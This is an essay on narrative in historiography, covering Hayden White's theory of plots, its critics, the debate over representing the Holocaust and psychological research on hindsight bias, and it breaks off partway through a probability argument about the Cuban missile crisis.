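Tocqueville starts much earlier. From the records of the royal administration at Tours, he concluded that the kings had concentrated power in Paris long before 1789. A village might need permission from the royal council to repair its church roof. The kings had taken local government away from the nobles but left them their tax exemptions, so peasants resented privileges that no longer came with any duties. When Louis XVI's ministers began reforms, the remaining abuses became harder to bear. The revolutionaries wanted freedom, but they abolished the nobility and the old self-governing bodies, which had been the last obstacles to central power, and ended up with a stronger state than the one they had overthrown.

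White held that neither man knew the facts better, but that they had different ideas about which kind of story suited the facts. *Stories about Stories about History* (Levisohn, 2002) quotes his general conclusion that the best grounds for preferring one perspective on history are "ultimately aesthetical or moral rather than epistemological".

The two books support this less well than White supposed. Tocqueville's central finding came from an archive, and other historians can check it. If he was right about who decided on church roofs, Michelet's readers have to give up the idea that the Revolution created a united France out of nothing. Historians can also look for evidence that somebody organised the attack on the Bastille. A romance that relied on a complete break with the past would lose much of its force if the evidence on these points contradicted it. Michelet's account of the Festival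 of the Federation could still hold, because people can discover that they are one nation while officials are increasing their control over it. The disagreement about whether equality and shared citizenship were worth accepting a more powerful state would remain, and it is moral, as White said.

White's labels also fit the books only loosely. Michelet's history reads as a romance up to July 1790, but as a whole it is closer to a tragedy. It ends a few days after the fall of Robespierre in 1794, when a boy of ten leaves a theatre with his parents and sees men, hat in hand, asking the departing audience whether "my master" needs a carriage. The boy does not understand the expression, because the Revolution has done away with masters, and his parents tell him only that Robespierre's death has changed a great deal.

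Tocqueville's book raises a different doubt. Much of it analyses institutions topic by topic, with little narrative. If it is still a tragedy, its tragic character comes largely from what Tocqueville thought he had found, and historians can take a tragic view of their findings without telling a story.

### A plot that nobody would accept

White sometimes admitted that facts limit the choice of plot. He wrote that a historian can "misfire", and did not suppose anyone would accept the life of President Kennedy as a comedy. He thought it an open question whether it should be told as a romance, a tragedy or a satire.

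Levisohn argues that this admission does more damage than White realised. White treated facts and narratives as different kinds of thing, holding that a statement of fact is true or false but that no fact can refute a narrative. Yet the assassination seems to refute a comedy about Kennedy. Levisohn explains that a biographer has already chosen a central character and a genre, which requires the story to begin at birth and end at death. The biographer and the readers also believe that a violent early death is a misfortune. Together with these premises, the assassination rules out the comedy, though it would not do so for someone who sincerely thought such a death a blessing.

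One of these premises is a value judgement, as White could point out, so the conclusion does not rest on evidence alone. But almost everyone shares the judgement, and a historian cannot drop it merely because a comedy would be more pleasing. *Hayden White's appeal to the historians (1998)*, which defends White, concedes that the complaint about his disregard for the limits set by facts is "not wholly unfounded". White later faced a much harder version of the question over Nazi crimes.

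Levisohn also challenges the distinction between facts and narratives, arguing that even a plain fact contains a small story. To see Julius Caesar cross the Rubicon, an observer must treat his movement from one side to the other as a single event with a beginning and an end. This argument proves little about plots like Tocqueville's, because the riverbanks mark where a crossing starts and stops, and a historian has nothing comparable to mark where a tragedy does.

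His account of where plots come from is more useful. A historian writing about life in a small French village in the early nineteenth century will already know general accounts of the Revolution, the Church and early industry, and can ask whether they hold for this village. Historians therefore get their plots partly from earlier historians, whose work has already faced some criticism, and not only from novels and plays.

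### Fifteen empty years

In *The Value of Narrativity in the Representation of Reality*, White compared three ways of recording the past: annals, chronicles and histories. Annals are lists of years with events written beside some of them. White's example was the *Annals of Saint Gall*, from a monastery in what is now Switzerland. The entries for 709 to 734 run roughly as follows:

- 709: Hard winter. Duke Gottfried died.
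- 710: A hard year, with poor crops.
- 712: Floods everywhere.
- 714: Pippin, mayor of the palace, died.
- 718: Charles laid waste the Saxons.
- 720: Charles fought the Saxons.
- 721: Theudo drove the Saracens out of Aquitaine.
- 722: Great crops.
- 725: The Saracens came for the first time.
- 731: The blessed Bede died.
- 732: Charles fought the Saracens at Poitiers, on a Saturday.

The other fifteen years are also listed, with nothing beside them. The annalist gives the day of the week for the battle of Poitiers but not the winner, and does not explain why Charles was fighting anyone. He has the Saracens leaving Aquitaine in 721 but coming "for the first time" in 725. The second entry may refer to Burgundy, which they raided that year, but a storyteller would have had to explain the discrepancy.

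White saw no central subject in the Annals of Saint Gall, and nothing to show that a battle mattered more than a flood. The only complete series in them is the list of years. The annalist counted the years from the birth of Christ and could leave it to God to end them.

White used "chronicle" for something fuller than a dated list. A chronicle has a subject and follows it at length, but it stops without concluding. His example was the history of France that Richer, a monk of Reims, wrote in the 990s. Richer says a good deal about the struggle between his patron, Gerbert, and a rival, Arnulf, over who should be archbishop of Reims. The manuscript trails off into notes, and in one of the last of them the pope lets Arnulf act as archbishop until a final decision.

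In a history in the full sense, the historian concludes by explaining what the events amounted to. White found an early approach to this in Dino Compagni's account of the feuds in Florence from 1280 to 1312. Compagni belonged to the losing faction, and he ended by warning the wicked citizens that the emperor, Henry VII, was coming to punish them.

White concluded that a story's ending expresses a moral judgement. Following the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, he connected the rise of historical narrative with law. People who live under laws can obey them, break them or fight over who should make them, and a historian who narrates these conflicts needs some authority for saying how they should have ended. Because events continue after a history ends, they cannot supply its ending, and White thought that the historian takes it from a view of right and wrong. He argued that narrative appeals to people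 because they wish real events had the "coherence, integrity, fullness, and closure" of an imaginary life.

Compagni fits this very well. He closed his book with the punishment he wanted, but it never happened. Henry besieged Florence in 1312, failed to take it and died the following year.

Richer's history fits White's argument less well. Gerbert became pope in 999 and confirmed his old rival Arnulf as archbishop. The dispute over Reims therefore had an end, which Richer could have reported without inventing anything if he had been writing a year or two later. He would still have had to choose whether to present it as a reconciliation or as a joke at his patron's expense. White's argument applies to that choice but not to the settlement itself, which was a fact about who held the office.

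Stories can also end without a moral. A geologist's account of how the Hawaiian Islands came to lie in a line can stop at the newest island, because the line has then been explained. In Danto's three-line form of explanation, too, the last line gives the later half of the change that needs explaining, such as Frederick V's exile in The Hague. The schema doesn't require calling the exile a just punishment for ambition. White was wrong to treat every ending as a summary of what the events meant, though he was right about the endings that do sum this up, which are the ones readers of national histories tend to remember.

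The annals support the claim about wishes less than they seem to. Many early annals grew out of notes that monks made beside tables for calculating the date of Easter, where there might be room for only a line. The same monks read the Bible and the lives of saints, which are full of stories with firm endings. So although their lists show that a record of real events does not have to be a story, they do not show that the monks saw a world without stories.

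Even if people want events to be coherent, that does not show that events are incoherent, just as a patient who hopes that a disease is curable is sometimes right. To establish that the coherence of a history "can only be imaginary", White needed a separate argument that real events lack it.

### Choosing events and inventing connections

The philosopher Noël Carroll denied that White had such an argument. In *Interpretation, History, and Narrative* (Carroll 2001, first published in 1990), he described White as holding that critics should judge historical narratives largely by the kind of truth that suits literature. Carroll agreed that historians make their narratives, but he pointed out that a narrative can still give accurate information about causes and effects, the conditions in which people acted and how they decided what to do.

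Tocqueville chose to write about Louis XVI's reforms and left out many other things that happened in the 1780s. Whether the reforms were connected to the Revolution did not depend on that choice, and Tocqueville offered evidence that they were. He noted that the Revolution was centred around Paris, where conditions had improved most, while the fiercest resistance came from areas near the mouth of the Loire, where the old order was most intact. The opposite pattern would have counted against his explanation, even if the story still read well as a tragedy.

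Carroll also accused White of holding narrative to an impossible standard. *Narrative Explanation* (Velleman, 2003) summarises the criticism as saying that White faults narrative for falling short of a complete reproduction of the past from no point of view, which nobody could produce and which might not be worth having. By that standard, the *Annals of Saint Gall* would also be fiction, since the annalist chose what to include.

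White asked whether the world really presents itself to perception as well-made stories, with central subjects and proper endings. Matravers replies that this is beside the point, because events have many properties that nobody present can see. The battle of Waterloo ended the Napoleonic wars, although no soldier on the field could have perceived that. Matravers adds that a representation need not attribute its own features to what it represents. A black-and-white photograph of a wedding does not represent the guests as wearing grey. Similarly, a historian has to begin a book about Waterloo with some incident, but need not claim that the battle began with it.

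White can still make his case without requiring a history to be a perfect copy of the past. He can accept that each causal link in a history is right or wrong, and ask what makes one whole history better than another when the links in both are sound. Carroll answered that historians select events by standards that experience has shown to track the truth. For instance, a history of the outbreak of the American Revolution that left out the debates over taxation would be inadequate. Matravers accepts the example but doubts that it helps with the hard cases, where two narratives meet the standard but leave readers with very different impressions.

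He illustrates this with Richard Attenborough's film *Gandhi* (1982). The film includes the march against the salt tax and Gandhi's efforts to stop violence between Hindus and Muslims. It omits what Gandhi said about Black Africans, such as his openly contemptuous description of them in an 1896 speech in Bombay. A critic could find the film misleading even if every scene were accurate.

This disagreement is partly about the film's subject. The Bombay speech is a side issue if the film is about Gandhi's campaign for Indian independence, but if it is about his moral character, omitting the speech is a serious fault, and McCullagh's rule against misleading omissions is enough to explain why. Carroll's standards therefore work better than Matravers allows once people agree on what a narrative is about, but they do not determine what it should be about. Michelet wrote about a people and Tocqueville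 about a state, and each could meet every reasonable standard for his own subject.

This conclusion is much more limited than White's claim that writing history is "a form of fiction making". It seriously weakens the first charge against narrative, that selection falsifies events. The charge about closure still applies to endings that judge the whole, because two historians with different subjects can reach different judgments without either being mistaken.

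### Tick and tock

In another essay, Carroll argued that the earlier events in a narrative must be causes of the later ones, or at least conditions without which the later ones would not have happened in the circumstances. He did not count "Aristarchus hypothesized the heliocentric system and then centuries later Copernicus discovered it again" as a narrative, because he assumed that the first discovery had no influence on the second.

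Velleman disagrees, using an example from Aristotle. A man murders Mitys of Argos, and later a statue of Mitys falls on the murderer and kills him. Even readers who think the statue fell by accident recognise a good story, because the murderer's death satisfies their indignation at the murder. Velleman concludes that a story is defined by arousing emotions in its audience and resolving them.

Velleman borrows an illustration from the critic Frank Kermode. A clock repeats the same sound, but people hear "tick-tock", with a beginning and an end. In experiments, listeners could accurately reproduce the interval within such a group of sounds but not the interval between one group and the next. Velleman thinks that emotions also divide into ticks and tocks. Fear and hope are beginnings because they make people act or wait for something, and what follows replaces them with another feeling. Grief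 and gratification are endings because they respond to a loss or gain that is already settled, and they don't push anyone to change it.

The final emotion also takes in the earlier ones, since people who grieve at the end of a tragedy grieve for the hopes they had along the way. They end with one attitude towards the whole series of events, and this is how Velleman explains what Mink meant by grasping many things together. They know how they feel about what happened but may not know why it happened.

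Velleman thinks that readers of history who have sorted out their feelings about the past easily believe they have sorted out the past itself. Such a reader "mistakes emotional closure for intellectual closure". Velleman thinks White is partly right here but misdescribed the mistake. Readers wrongly believe that the book has answered their questions about causes, but hardly any of them believe that events stopped where the book does.

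A reader who follows Michelet from the hunger and fear of 1789 to the joy of the Festival may feel that they understand the Revolution. One test of that understanding is whether they can explain why it broke out in France and not in the German states, where many peasants bore heavier feudal burdens. Tocqueville asked this question and answered that French peasants had become landowners, so the remaining dues fell on their own property. His book can leave a reader as sad as a tragedy would, but it also gives them something to say about what would have happened under other conditions. A book can therefore offer both emotional closure and explanation, but a reader has to check for the explanation separately.

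Velleman's definition of a story is too narrow. The essayist Walter Benjamin retold a tale from Herodotus about Psammenitus, a defeated king of Egypt. Psammenitus watches without emotion as his daughter passes dressed as a slave and his son goes to be executed, then beats his head in grief when he sees an old servant among the prisoners. Benjamin stops there and praises Herodotus for explaining nothing. Velleman replies that such a tale invites the audience to finish the story, and that people call it a story only by extension. In fact, Herodotus has Psammenitus go on to explain that his own troubles were too great for tears but that the old man's misfortune deserved them, and the Persians present weep. That ending fits Velleman's definition, but Benjamin's version is recognisably a story too, even though it resolves nothing. Velleman's warning about closure requires only the weaker claim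 that many stories resolve emotions, which is hard to deny.

Velleman's warning supports the fourth charge, that a smooth account makes readers more confident than the evidence warrants. Carroll's defence of causal connections does not answer this charge, because a story can get every cause right and still leave people surer than those causes justify. However, Velleman reports no experiment on readers. His evidence is that people who hear about Mitys's murderer tend to think "Aha! Of course", when they should be wondering how likely it is that a statue would fall on that particular man.

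Researchers could test the claim with two accounts of an unfamiliar revolution that give the same causes, only one of which resolves readers' hopes and fears. They would ask readers how well they thought they understood the events, and then what would probably have happened if, for example, the harvest had been good. If readers of the resolved version felt surer but answered the second question no better, Velleman would be right. If they also answered it better, perhaps because the ending helped them remember the causes, the emotion would have contributed to their understanding.

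Velleman was most worried about courts. He compared encouraging lawyers to argue by telling stories to encouraging politicians to argue by telling jokes, since both may win people over without giving them a reason. Jurors at least hear the other side's story before they decide, while someone who reads only Michelet doesn't get a competing account.

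## The Holocaust: whether facts can rule out a plot

On 4 October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke openly to SS generals in Posen about the murder of the Jews. He said that most of them knew what it was like to see a thousand corpses lying together. He praised them for going through with the killing while remaining decent, and called this a glorious page of German history that would never be written. In White's scheme this story is a romance, because its heroes face a terrible task and rise above it. White held that the best grounds for preferring one account of the past to another are ultimately aesthetic or moral. A critic who agreed could condemn Himmler's story as wicked but would have little basis for saying that it misrepresents what happened.

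By 1990 this question mattered outside academic debate. According to *Récit ou dialogue ?* (Rossi 2025), writers such as Robert Faurisson had spent the 1980s disputing the facts of the extermination camps, while historians were beginning to realise how soon the last survivors would die. That year the historian Saul Friedländer invited White and several of his critics to a conference in Los Angeles, and published the papers as *Probing the Limits of Representation* (1992).

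### What White conceded

In his paper, which also appeared in Croatian as *Historijska pripovjednost i problem istine u historijskom prikazivanju* (2004), White asked whether the facts of Nazism limit the kinds of story that anyone can responsibly tell about it. He answered that a critic may appeal to the facts to reject a comic or pastoral account, but only if its author offers it as literally true and claims to have found the plot in the events rather than imposed it on them. The objection would not apply to an ironic comedy, because its target might be other people's cheerful versions. White greatly admired Art Spiegelman's *Maus*, a comic strip in which Jews are mice and Germans are cats, and the son's struggle to get the story out of his father is part of the story.

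Many readers took this as a retreat. Martin Jay, another contributor, complained that White had undercut the most powerful part of his own critique. Stone (2011), in *How should we write the History of the Holocaust?*, replies that White kept his main claim. Stone argues that White had never thought historians choose plots arbitrarily, and that he accepted that evidence can change a narrative but still denied that the record itself reveals what the past means.

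White conceded more than this defence suggests. On the imposition view, any author who claims to have found a plot in the events of the Third Reich is mistaken, whether the plot is a tragedy or a comedy. But White singled out comedy and pastoral, so he must have thought they fit these events worse than tragedy does. If so, the facts, together with ordinary beliefs about suffering and death, count against some plots, much as Kennedy's assassination counts against telling his life as a comedy.

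White's second condition is also doubtful. Comedy in his sense ends in reconciliation, so a historian who announces "I have chosen to tell this as a comedy" still implies that the opposing sides made peace. Readers can check that against what happened to the people in the book.

### Hillgruber's tragedy

White's main example was a professional history, *Zweierlei Untergang* ("Two Kinds of Ruin", 1986) by the German historian Andreas Hillgruber. The book treats the destruction of the German empire and the end of European Jewry separately. Hillgruber suggested that the army's defence of the eastern front in the last winter of the war could properly be told as a tragedy, but he did not name the kind of story that would suit the murder of the Jews.

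According to White, critics objected that Hillgruber had put dramatic effect before analysis. They also argued that he could give the army tragic dignity only by forgetting that its resistance allowed the killing of many Jews whom an earlier surrender might have saved, and that separating the two stories was morally offensive and bad scholarship.

White thought that Hillgruber had broken no rule of respectable narrative history. He had narrowed his subject, cast the participants in a conflict and used a familiar genre, tragedy. That choice helped determine whom he included, since even the villains of a tragedy have some nobility. White suggested that Hillgruber wanted a hero, and contrasted him with the historian Johan Huizinga, who reportedly said he had left Joan of Arc out of his book on the late Middle Ages because he did not want his story to have a heroine.

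Historians may narrow their subjects, but the objection about the army's resistance holds even within Hillgruber's narrow one. He honours the soldiers largely for giving German civilians time to flee the Red Army, and a historian who credits the defence with saving those lives must also count the deaths it made possible. At the end of January 1945, guards marched several thousand Jewish prisoners, most of them women, across East Prussia to Palmnicken on the Baltic coast and shot most of the survivors by the sea. German troops held that stretch of coast until April.

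A historian could still write a tragedy that included Palmnicken, about soldiers who protected their own people and in doing so prolonged a mass murder. The historian would have to judge the soldiers much more harshly, which shows how much the heroic version depends on leaving out such deaths.

### One witness

Carlo Ginzburg, an Italian historian, thought White's position left historians defenceless against Holocaust deniers. His paper, "Just One Witness", begins with the 1348 massacre of the Jews of La Baume in Provence. One man survived because he had left for Avignon ten days earlier, and he wrote a few lines about the massacre on a Torah scroll. The historian Joseph Shatzmiller later identified him as Dayas Quinoni by comparing those lines with a tax register. An old legal maxim says that one witness is no witness, but a lecture outline from the Collège de France notes that historians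 cannot apply it. If they did, they would have to disregard the only person left to describe what happened.

Ginzburg also discussed testimony that sounds like literature. *Relações de força e limites da ética historiográfica* (Cunha, 2014) describes Ginzburg's comparison of an old story, in which forty Jews kill themselves and two survive, with the death camp at Belzec, where, by the figures he used, 600,000 people died and two survived. Historians who keep meeting the tale of the two survivors may reasonably suspect a literary convention, but at Belzec the convention matched the facts. A familiar plot is therefore weak evidence that the teller imposed it on events.

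The rest of Ginzburg's attack is weaker. He traced White's ideas to the philosophers Benedetto Croce and Giovanni Gentile, the latter a leading Fascist, and argued that White could tell an interpretation from a lie only by its effectiveness. According to Partisan Review (1994), he concluded that White would have to accept even Faurisson's narrative as true. But an idea's origins do not show that it is false, and White had explicitly rejected the suggestion that his theory lets people deny that events took place. The point about effectiveness is more serious, because if an interpretation's merit lay in what it does for those who accept it, Himmler's would count as a good one for the SS.

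Ginzburg cited the critic Renato Serra for support. Serra had watched soldiers leave for Libya in 1912 and wrote that nobody would ever be able to tell what they went through. Leavitt (2018), in *Probing the limits of Crocean historicism*, finds this a strange choice, because Serra was doubting whether historians can grasp the past. But Serra's doubt makes sense only if the soldiers had experiences that a historian could miss, and Ginzburg's argument requires only that they had them.

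Ginzburg's best argument comes from his own research. In *The Cheese and the Worms* (1976), he used the records of the Inquisition's trials of Menocchio, a sixteenth-century miller. The inquisitors wanted a heresy they could recognise, but as Rossi explains, Ginzburg thought they also wrote down beliefs that did not fit their categories. A document can therefore preserve things that do not suit the story its author was trying to tell.

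### What the policemen admitted

In his paper, Christopher Browning applied this kind of reading to killers. He had studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of mostly middle-aged men from Hamburg, and according to Partisan Review, he examined how and why he told the battalion's history as he did. He defended entering into the killers' daily lives and psychology as a complement to the victims' history.

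Browning's main evidence was what the men told West German investigators some twenty years later, when they had good reason to lie. On 13 July 1942, the battalion shot about 1,500 Jews from the Polish town of Józefów. A number of the men described how their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had begun by offering to excuse older men who did not feel up to the task, and how about a dozen had stepped forward. Those who went on to shoot had little reason to invent this, since the most convenient story for a defendant was that decent men had to kill or die themselves. Browning could compare their statements, and the offer is enough to rule out a plot in which nobody at Józefów had a choice.

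Daniel Goldhagen later used the same interrogations to write a rival history, *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He explained the killings by a specifically German hatred of Jews, while Browning put more weight on conformity and deference to authority. Browning answered that the battalion had included fourteen men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in the culture Goldhagen described, and that no witness mentioned them behaving differently. This is weak evidence, since the investigators may never have asked. But it bears on which history is better, even though both writers accepted that the shootings took place.

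### Writing in the middle voice

The philosopher Berel Lang held that only a literal chronicle of the genocide is fully acceptable, because figures of speech draw attention to the author and turn an impersonal crime into a story about individuals. White replied that Lang would then have to reject every narrative history of the genocide, because no story is free of figures of speech.

White thought the genocide could be represented, but that it needed the kind of writing that novelists such as Virginia Woolf had developed. In their work, no narrator stands outside events knowing all the facts, and doubt replaces the orderly sequence of episodes. He compared this kind of writing to the middle voice in ancient Greek, a verb form used when the person acting is also affected by the action. His model was Primo Levi, a chemist who survived Auschwitz. Levi ends *The Periodic Table* by following a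 carbon atom from a glass of milk into his own brain, where it helps move the hand that writes the last full stop.

A narrator who knows no more than the deportees suits a survivor's testimony better than a historian's account of how the deportations worked, because such a narrator cannot explain who ordered the trains. *Toward a Received History of the Holocaust*, an essay by James Young, proposes a compromise with two strands, a survivor's story and a description of the later historian's relationship to it.

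Friedländer's two-volume *Nazi Germany and the Jews* sets victims' diaries beside an ordinary account of German policy. Stone reports that most Holocaust historians considered his use of these voices a major advance. The first chapter of the second volume opens with Victor Klemperer, a Jewish scholar in Dresden, hearing from a butcher's boy on 1 September 1939 that war with Poland had begun and that Britain and France were staying neutral. Both countries declared war two days later. Friedländer could keep the error in the text and correct it, so readers see both what Klemperer feared and what he could not have known.

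### Judging a whole narrative

A history written today from Himmler's speech would contain some false statements. Himmler told the generals that any Jews left in German cities would have been saboteurs and agitators, and his story needs that imaginary danger to give its heroes something to overcome. A more careful author might drop the claim and get every remaining sentence right, yet still mislead readers about the cause or scale of the killing. An author who avoided this too, but still admired the murders, would be making a moral error that documents could not correct.

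White could accept the first criticism, since he never denied that statements of fact can be false. He could also accept the moral one, because he thought values guide the choice of plot. A defender of the imposition view can even agree that a plot may misrepresent true facts, if this means that the plot gives readers false beliefs about causes or quantities, not that the events already had one correct plot. But giving readers false beliefs is an epistemic fault, so anyone who agrees has to give up White's claim that the grounds for preferring a narrative are ultimately only aesthetic or moral.

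A critic can look for such faults by putting an omitted fact back into the story and asking whether its ending still holds. Adding the shootings at Palmnicken to Hillgruber's tragedy changes its verdict on the army, whereas adding the weather there would change nothing. This test makes McCullagh's rule against misleading omissions more precise by showing which omissions the plot depends on. Cronon's requirement that a story not contradict known facts is too weak to rule out these omissions, since a historian can leave out an awkward fact without contradicting it.

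A history can include every relevant event and still explain it wrongly, so the weight it gives to each cause needs a separate check. If the policemen at Józefów shot mainly because they feared execution, men who refused should have been punished. In decades of trials, defence lawyers failed to document a single case of a German facing such a punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. A history that made fear of execution the main cause would be wrong even if every man who mentioned that fear was sincere.

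Disproportion is the hardest fault to prove in a history. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has recognised fewer than 30,000 non-Jews for risking their lives to save Jews, while the Germans and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews. Someone could write a long, hopeful book entirely about true rescues. It might be an excellent history of rescue, but it would be a badly misleading history of the Holocaust, and adding one accurate sentence about the six million would hardly help. Researchers could measure the effect by asking its readers what share of Europe's Jews survived. If those readers consistently guessed too high, and readers of other histories did not, the book would have misinformed them even though every sentence in it was true.

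More than one history can pass all these tests. Raul Hilberg described the genocide as the work of a bureaucracy, while Friedländer gave its victims a much larger place. In *Historical Experience and Cognition*, Dan Diner argues that the meaning of Nazism depends on the historian's perspective, and that the victims' experience can be a source of understanding. For example, some Jewish leaders in the ghettos hoped to save lives by making their communities useful to the German war economy, but the Germans killed the workers anyway. The murders can look like an efficient means to an end from the bureaucracy's perspective, but these leaders had tested that assumption and found it false.

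## The Cuban missile crisis: how knowing the outcome changes judgement

The Jewish leaders who hoped that war work would save the ghettos did not know the outcome, but readers who do know it may think the leaders should have foreseen it. The literary scholar Michael André Bernstein objected to such judgements in *Foregone Conclusions* (1994). He used the term *backshadowing* for cases where a narrator and an audience who know the outcome judge people in the past as though they should have known it too. He was thinking mainly of the Jews of Austria and Germany, whom later writers had portrayed as blind for staying where they were. Gary Saul Morson, a scholar of Russian literature, made a related argument the same year in *Narrative and Freedom*. Both recommended *sideshadowing*, which means keeping in mind what else could have happened.

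In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield had objected more broadly to histories that lead up to the present and sort people into those who helped to bring it about and those who stood in the way. The result, he wrote, is "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". One of his examples was religious liberty, which historians credited to the Protestant reformers. The reformers had wanted toleration no more than their Catholic opponents did, and it came out of a long conflict between them whose outcome neither side had intended.

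These complaints about teleology depend on the assumption that knowing an outcome distorts people's judgement of how likely it was. Psychologists have tested this assumption since 1975, in one case by asking experts about the Cuban missile crisis. On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the president had put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Those odds can seem too high to someone who knows that the crisis ended peacefully, perhaps because that person is better informed than Kennedy was, or perhaps only because they can't set aside their knowledge of the outcome.

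### The British and the Gurkhas

Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), used a war that his participants were unlikely to know about. They read a passage of about 150 words on the British campaign of 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave, and fought on ground that suited them. The British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, and their troops suffered from the heat and cold. One group read only this. Each of four other groups read the same passage with a last sentence giving one of four outcomes as what had really happened, so three of these groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been in the light of the passage. These are the average answers of 100 English-speaking students in Jerusalem, with twenty in each group:

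| Outcome | Probability given by students who read no ending | Probability given by students who read that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran similar tests with a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. An outcome's probability rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He also expressed the change in odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. The odds of a British victory rose from about 0.51 (0.338/0.662) to about 1.34 (0.572/0.428), a factor of 2.6. The average factor across all the comparisons was just under two.

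The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. In a second run of the Gurkha test, Fischhoff asked Hebrew-speaking students to rate the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. One statement said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that the British had won rated it 5.78, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. The reverses can be read as a lesson that led to a British victory, but they are only a detail if the Gurkhas won. Judging relevance is closer to historians' work than estimating probabilities, since historians seldom state odds but constantly decide what to include. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney, who said that historians make an existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

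None of this yet shows that the students made a mistake, because an outcome is evidence about the conditions that produced it. Suppose a coin is so bent that you have no idea how often it lands heads. Before the first toss you might put the chance of heads at one half. If it lands heads, the usual calculation for someone who started out wholly ignorant rightly raises the chance to two-thirds. Similarly, a reader who learns that the Gurkhas won can reasonably conclude that mountain warfare was harder for the British than the passage had made it seem. Fischhoff accepted that some learning of this kind was possible, and that nobody can prove an estimate for a single war wrong.

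His next two experiments are more telling because their questions had right answers. He told 80 new students an outcome and asked them to respond as they would have if they had not known it. If they could do this, their answers would match those of students who had not been told. Instead, they rated the outcome 9.2 points more probable on average, a shift almost as large as before. A further group had to guess how other students who did not know the outcome had answered, and the shift was 8.7 points.

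The instruction to ignore the outcome largely worked for the Gurkha war, an example people often retell, though it failed for the other three events. When Fischhoff asked students to disregard the ending, those who had read of a British victory gave it a probability of 29.8 per cent, against 29.4 per cent from students who had not known the outcome. Estimates for two of the other outcomes fell slightly, and only the estimate for the peace settlement rose much. Fischhoff saw no reason for this apart from sampling error, and he may be right, because the groups were small. However, when students guessed what others had said about the same war, a report of a Gurkha victory raised the estimate for that outcome from 24.5 to 42.6 per cent.

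### How well the finding has held up

Hindsight bias has become one of the most studied errors of judgement. *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias* (Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, 2012) cites an analysis of 252 results from 95 studies that found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, about 65 per cent of people who do not know an outcome rate it as less likely than the average person who does. The bias is therefore real but modest on average, and many people who know the outcome judge much as they would have without knowing it.

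FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's original experiments and two failures. In the successful one, a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues, 890 people were asked to ignore the outcome, and the effect was 0.60 standard deviations, larger than usual. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, gave the same test to 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. The two failures may not be independent, because both studies also looked for a link with depressive symptoms. Together with the larger analysis, these results give little reason to doubt that the bias exists, though its size probably varies between settings.

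The way a question is asked also affects hindsight judgements. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, gave 90 people short scenarios, such as an attempt to weaken a hurricane with a chemical. When participants were shown the outcome and told to ignore it, they rated its probability at 58.9 per cent on average. The average fell to 49.2 per cent when they then saw the same scenario without the outcome, almost matching the estimates of people who had never seen it. On this evidence, people can disregard an outcome they know. Salmen and colleagues suggest that participants took the prominent display of the outcome as a sign that they should use it, despite the instructions.

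The researchers had explained hindsight bias to everyone at the start, so participants may instead have worked out which answer was wanted the second time and lowered their figure to match. Either way, the result counts against the idea that knowing the outcome permanently changes judgement. It is less reassuring for historians, who cannot leave out the outcome and whose readers already know that Khrushchev withdrew the missiles.

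In his retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them to reconstruct past perspectives might help. Asking people to think of other outcomes has had mixed results. Wu and colleagues count 18 questions on which researchers tried it, and the bias shrank significantly on ten and grew on two. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these experiments, which used the Gurkha war again. People who had to produce two thoughts about an alternative outcome came to think it more likely, while those who had to produce ten came to think it less likely. Presumably two thoughts came easily, but people who struggled to find ten took the difficulty as a sign that the alternative had been far-fetched.

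### Thirteen days, taken apart

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, who had no theory of Anglo-Nepalese relations to defend. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied professional observers of world politics. Part of their research dealt with "close calls", claims that a small change would have sent history another way. Experts who believed in a general law, for example that nuclear weapons keep great powers from fighting, tended to reject close calls that cast doubt on it, such as the claim that the superpowers nearly went to war. This tendency was strongest among people with a high *need for closure*, who like definite answers and dislike ambiguity. The experts who rejected close calls were using something like the general laws Hempel asked for to dismiss cases that might have counted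 against those laws.

For the missile crisis, Tetlock and Lebow asked when some form of peaceful ending became inevitable, and how likely it had been on each earlier day of the crisis. They also asked when all the more violent endings became impossible, and how likely those had been on each earlier day. The answers to the first pair of questions trace a curve that climbs towards certainty, and the answers to the second trace one that falls towards zero. Since the crisis had to end either peacefully or more violently, the two curves are two ways of saying the same thing. For any day,

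P(peaceful ending) + P(more violent ending) = 1

Some experts considered the more violent endings as a single category. Others first had to divide that category into smaller ones, a procedure known as *unpacking*. They separated violence that stayed in the Caribbean from violence that spread beyond it, then split each of those into cases with fewer than 100 casualties and cases with 100 or more, and finally split the bloodier cases into conventional and nuclear. They then judged the probability of each of the six resulting kinds of violent ending.

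Unpacking should make no difference to the total. If V₁ to V₆ are the six kinds, no two of which can happen together, then

P(more violent ending) = P(V₁) + P(V₂) + … + P(V₆)

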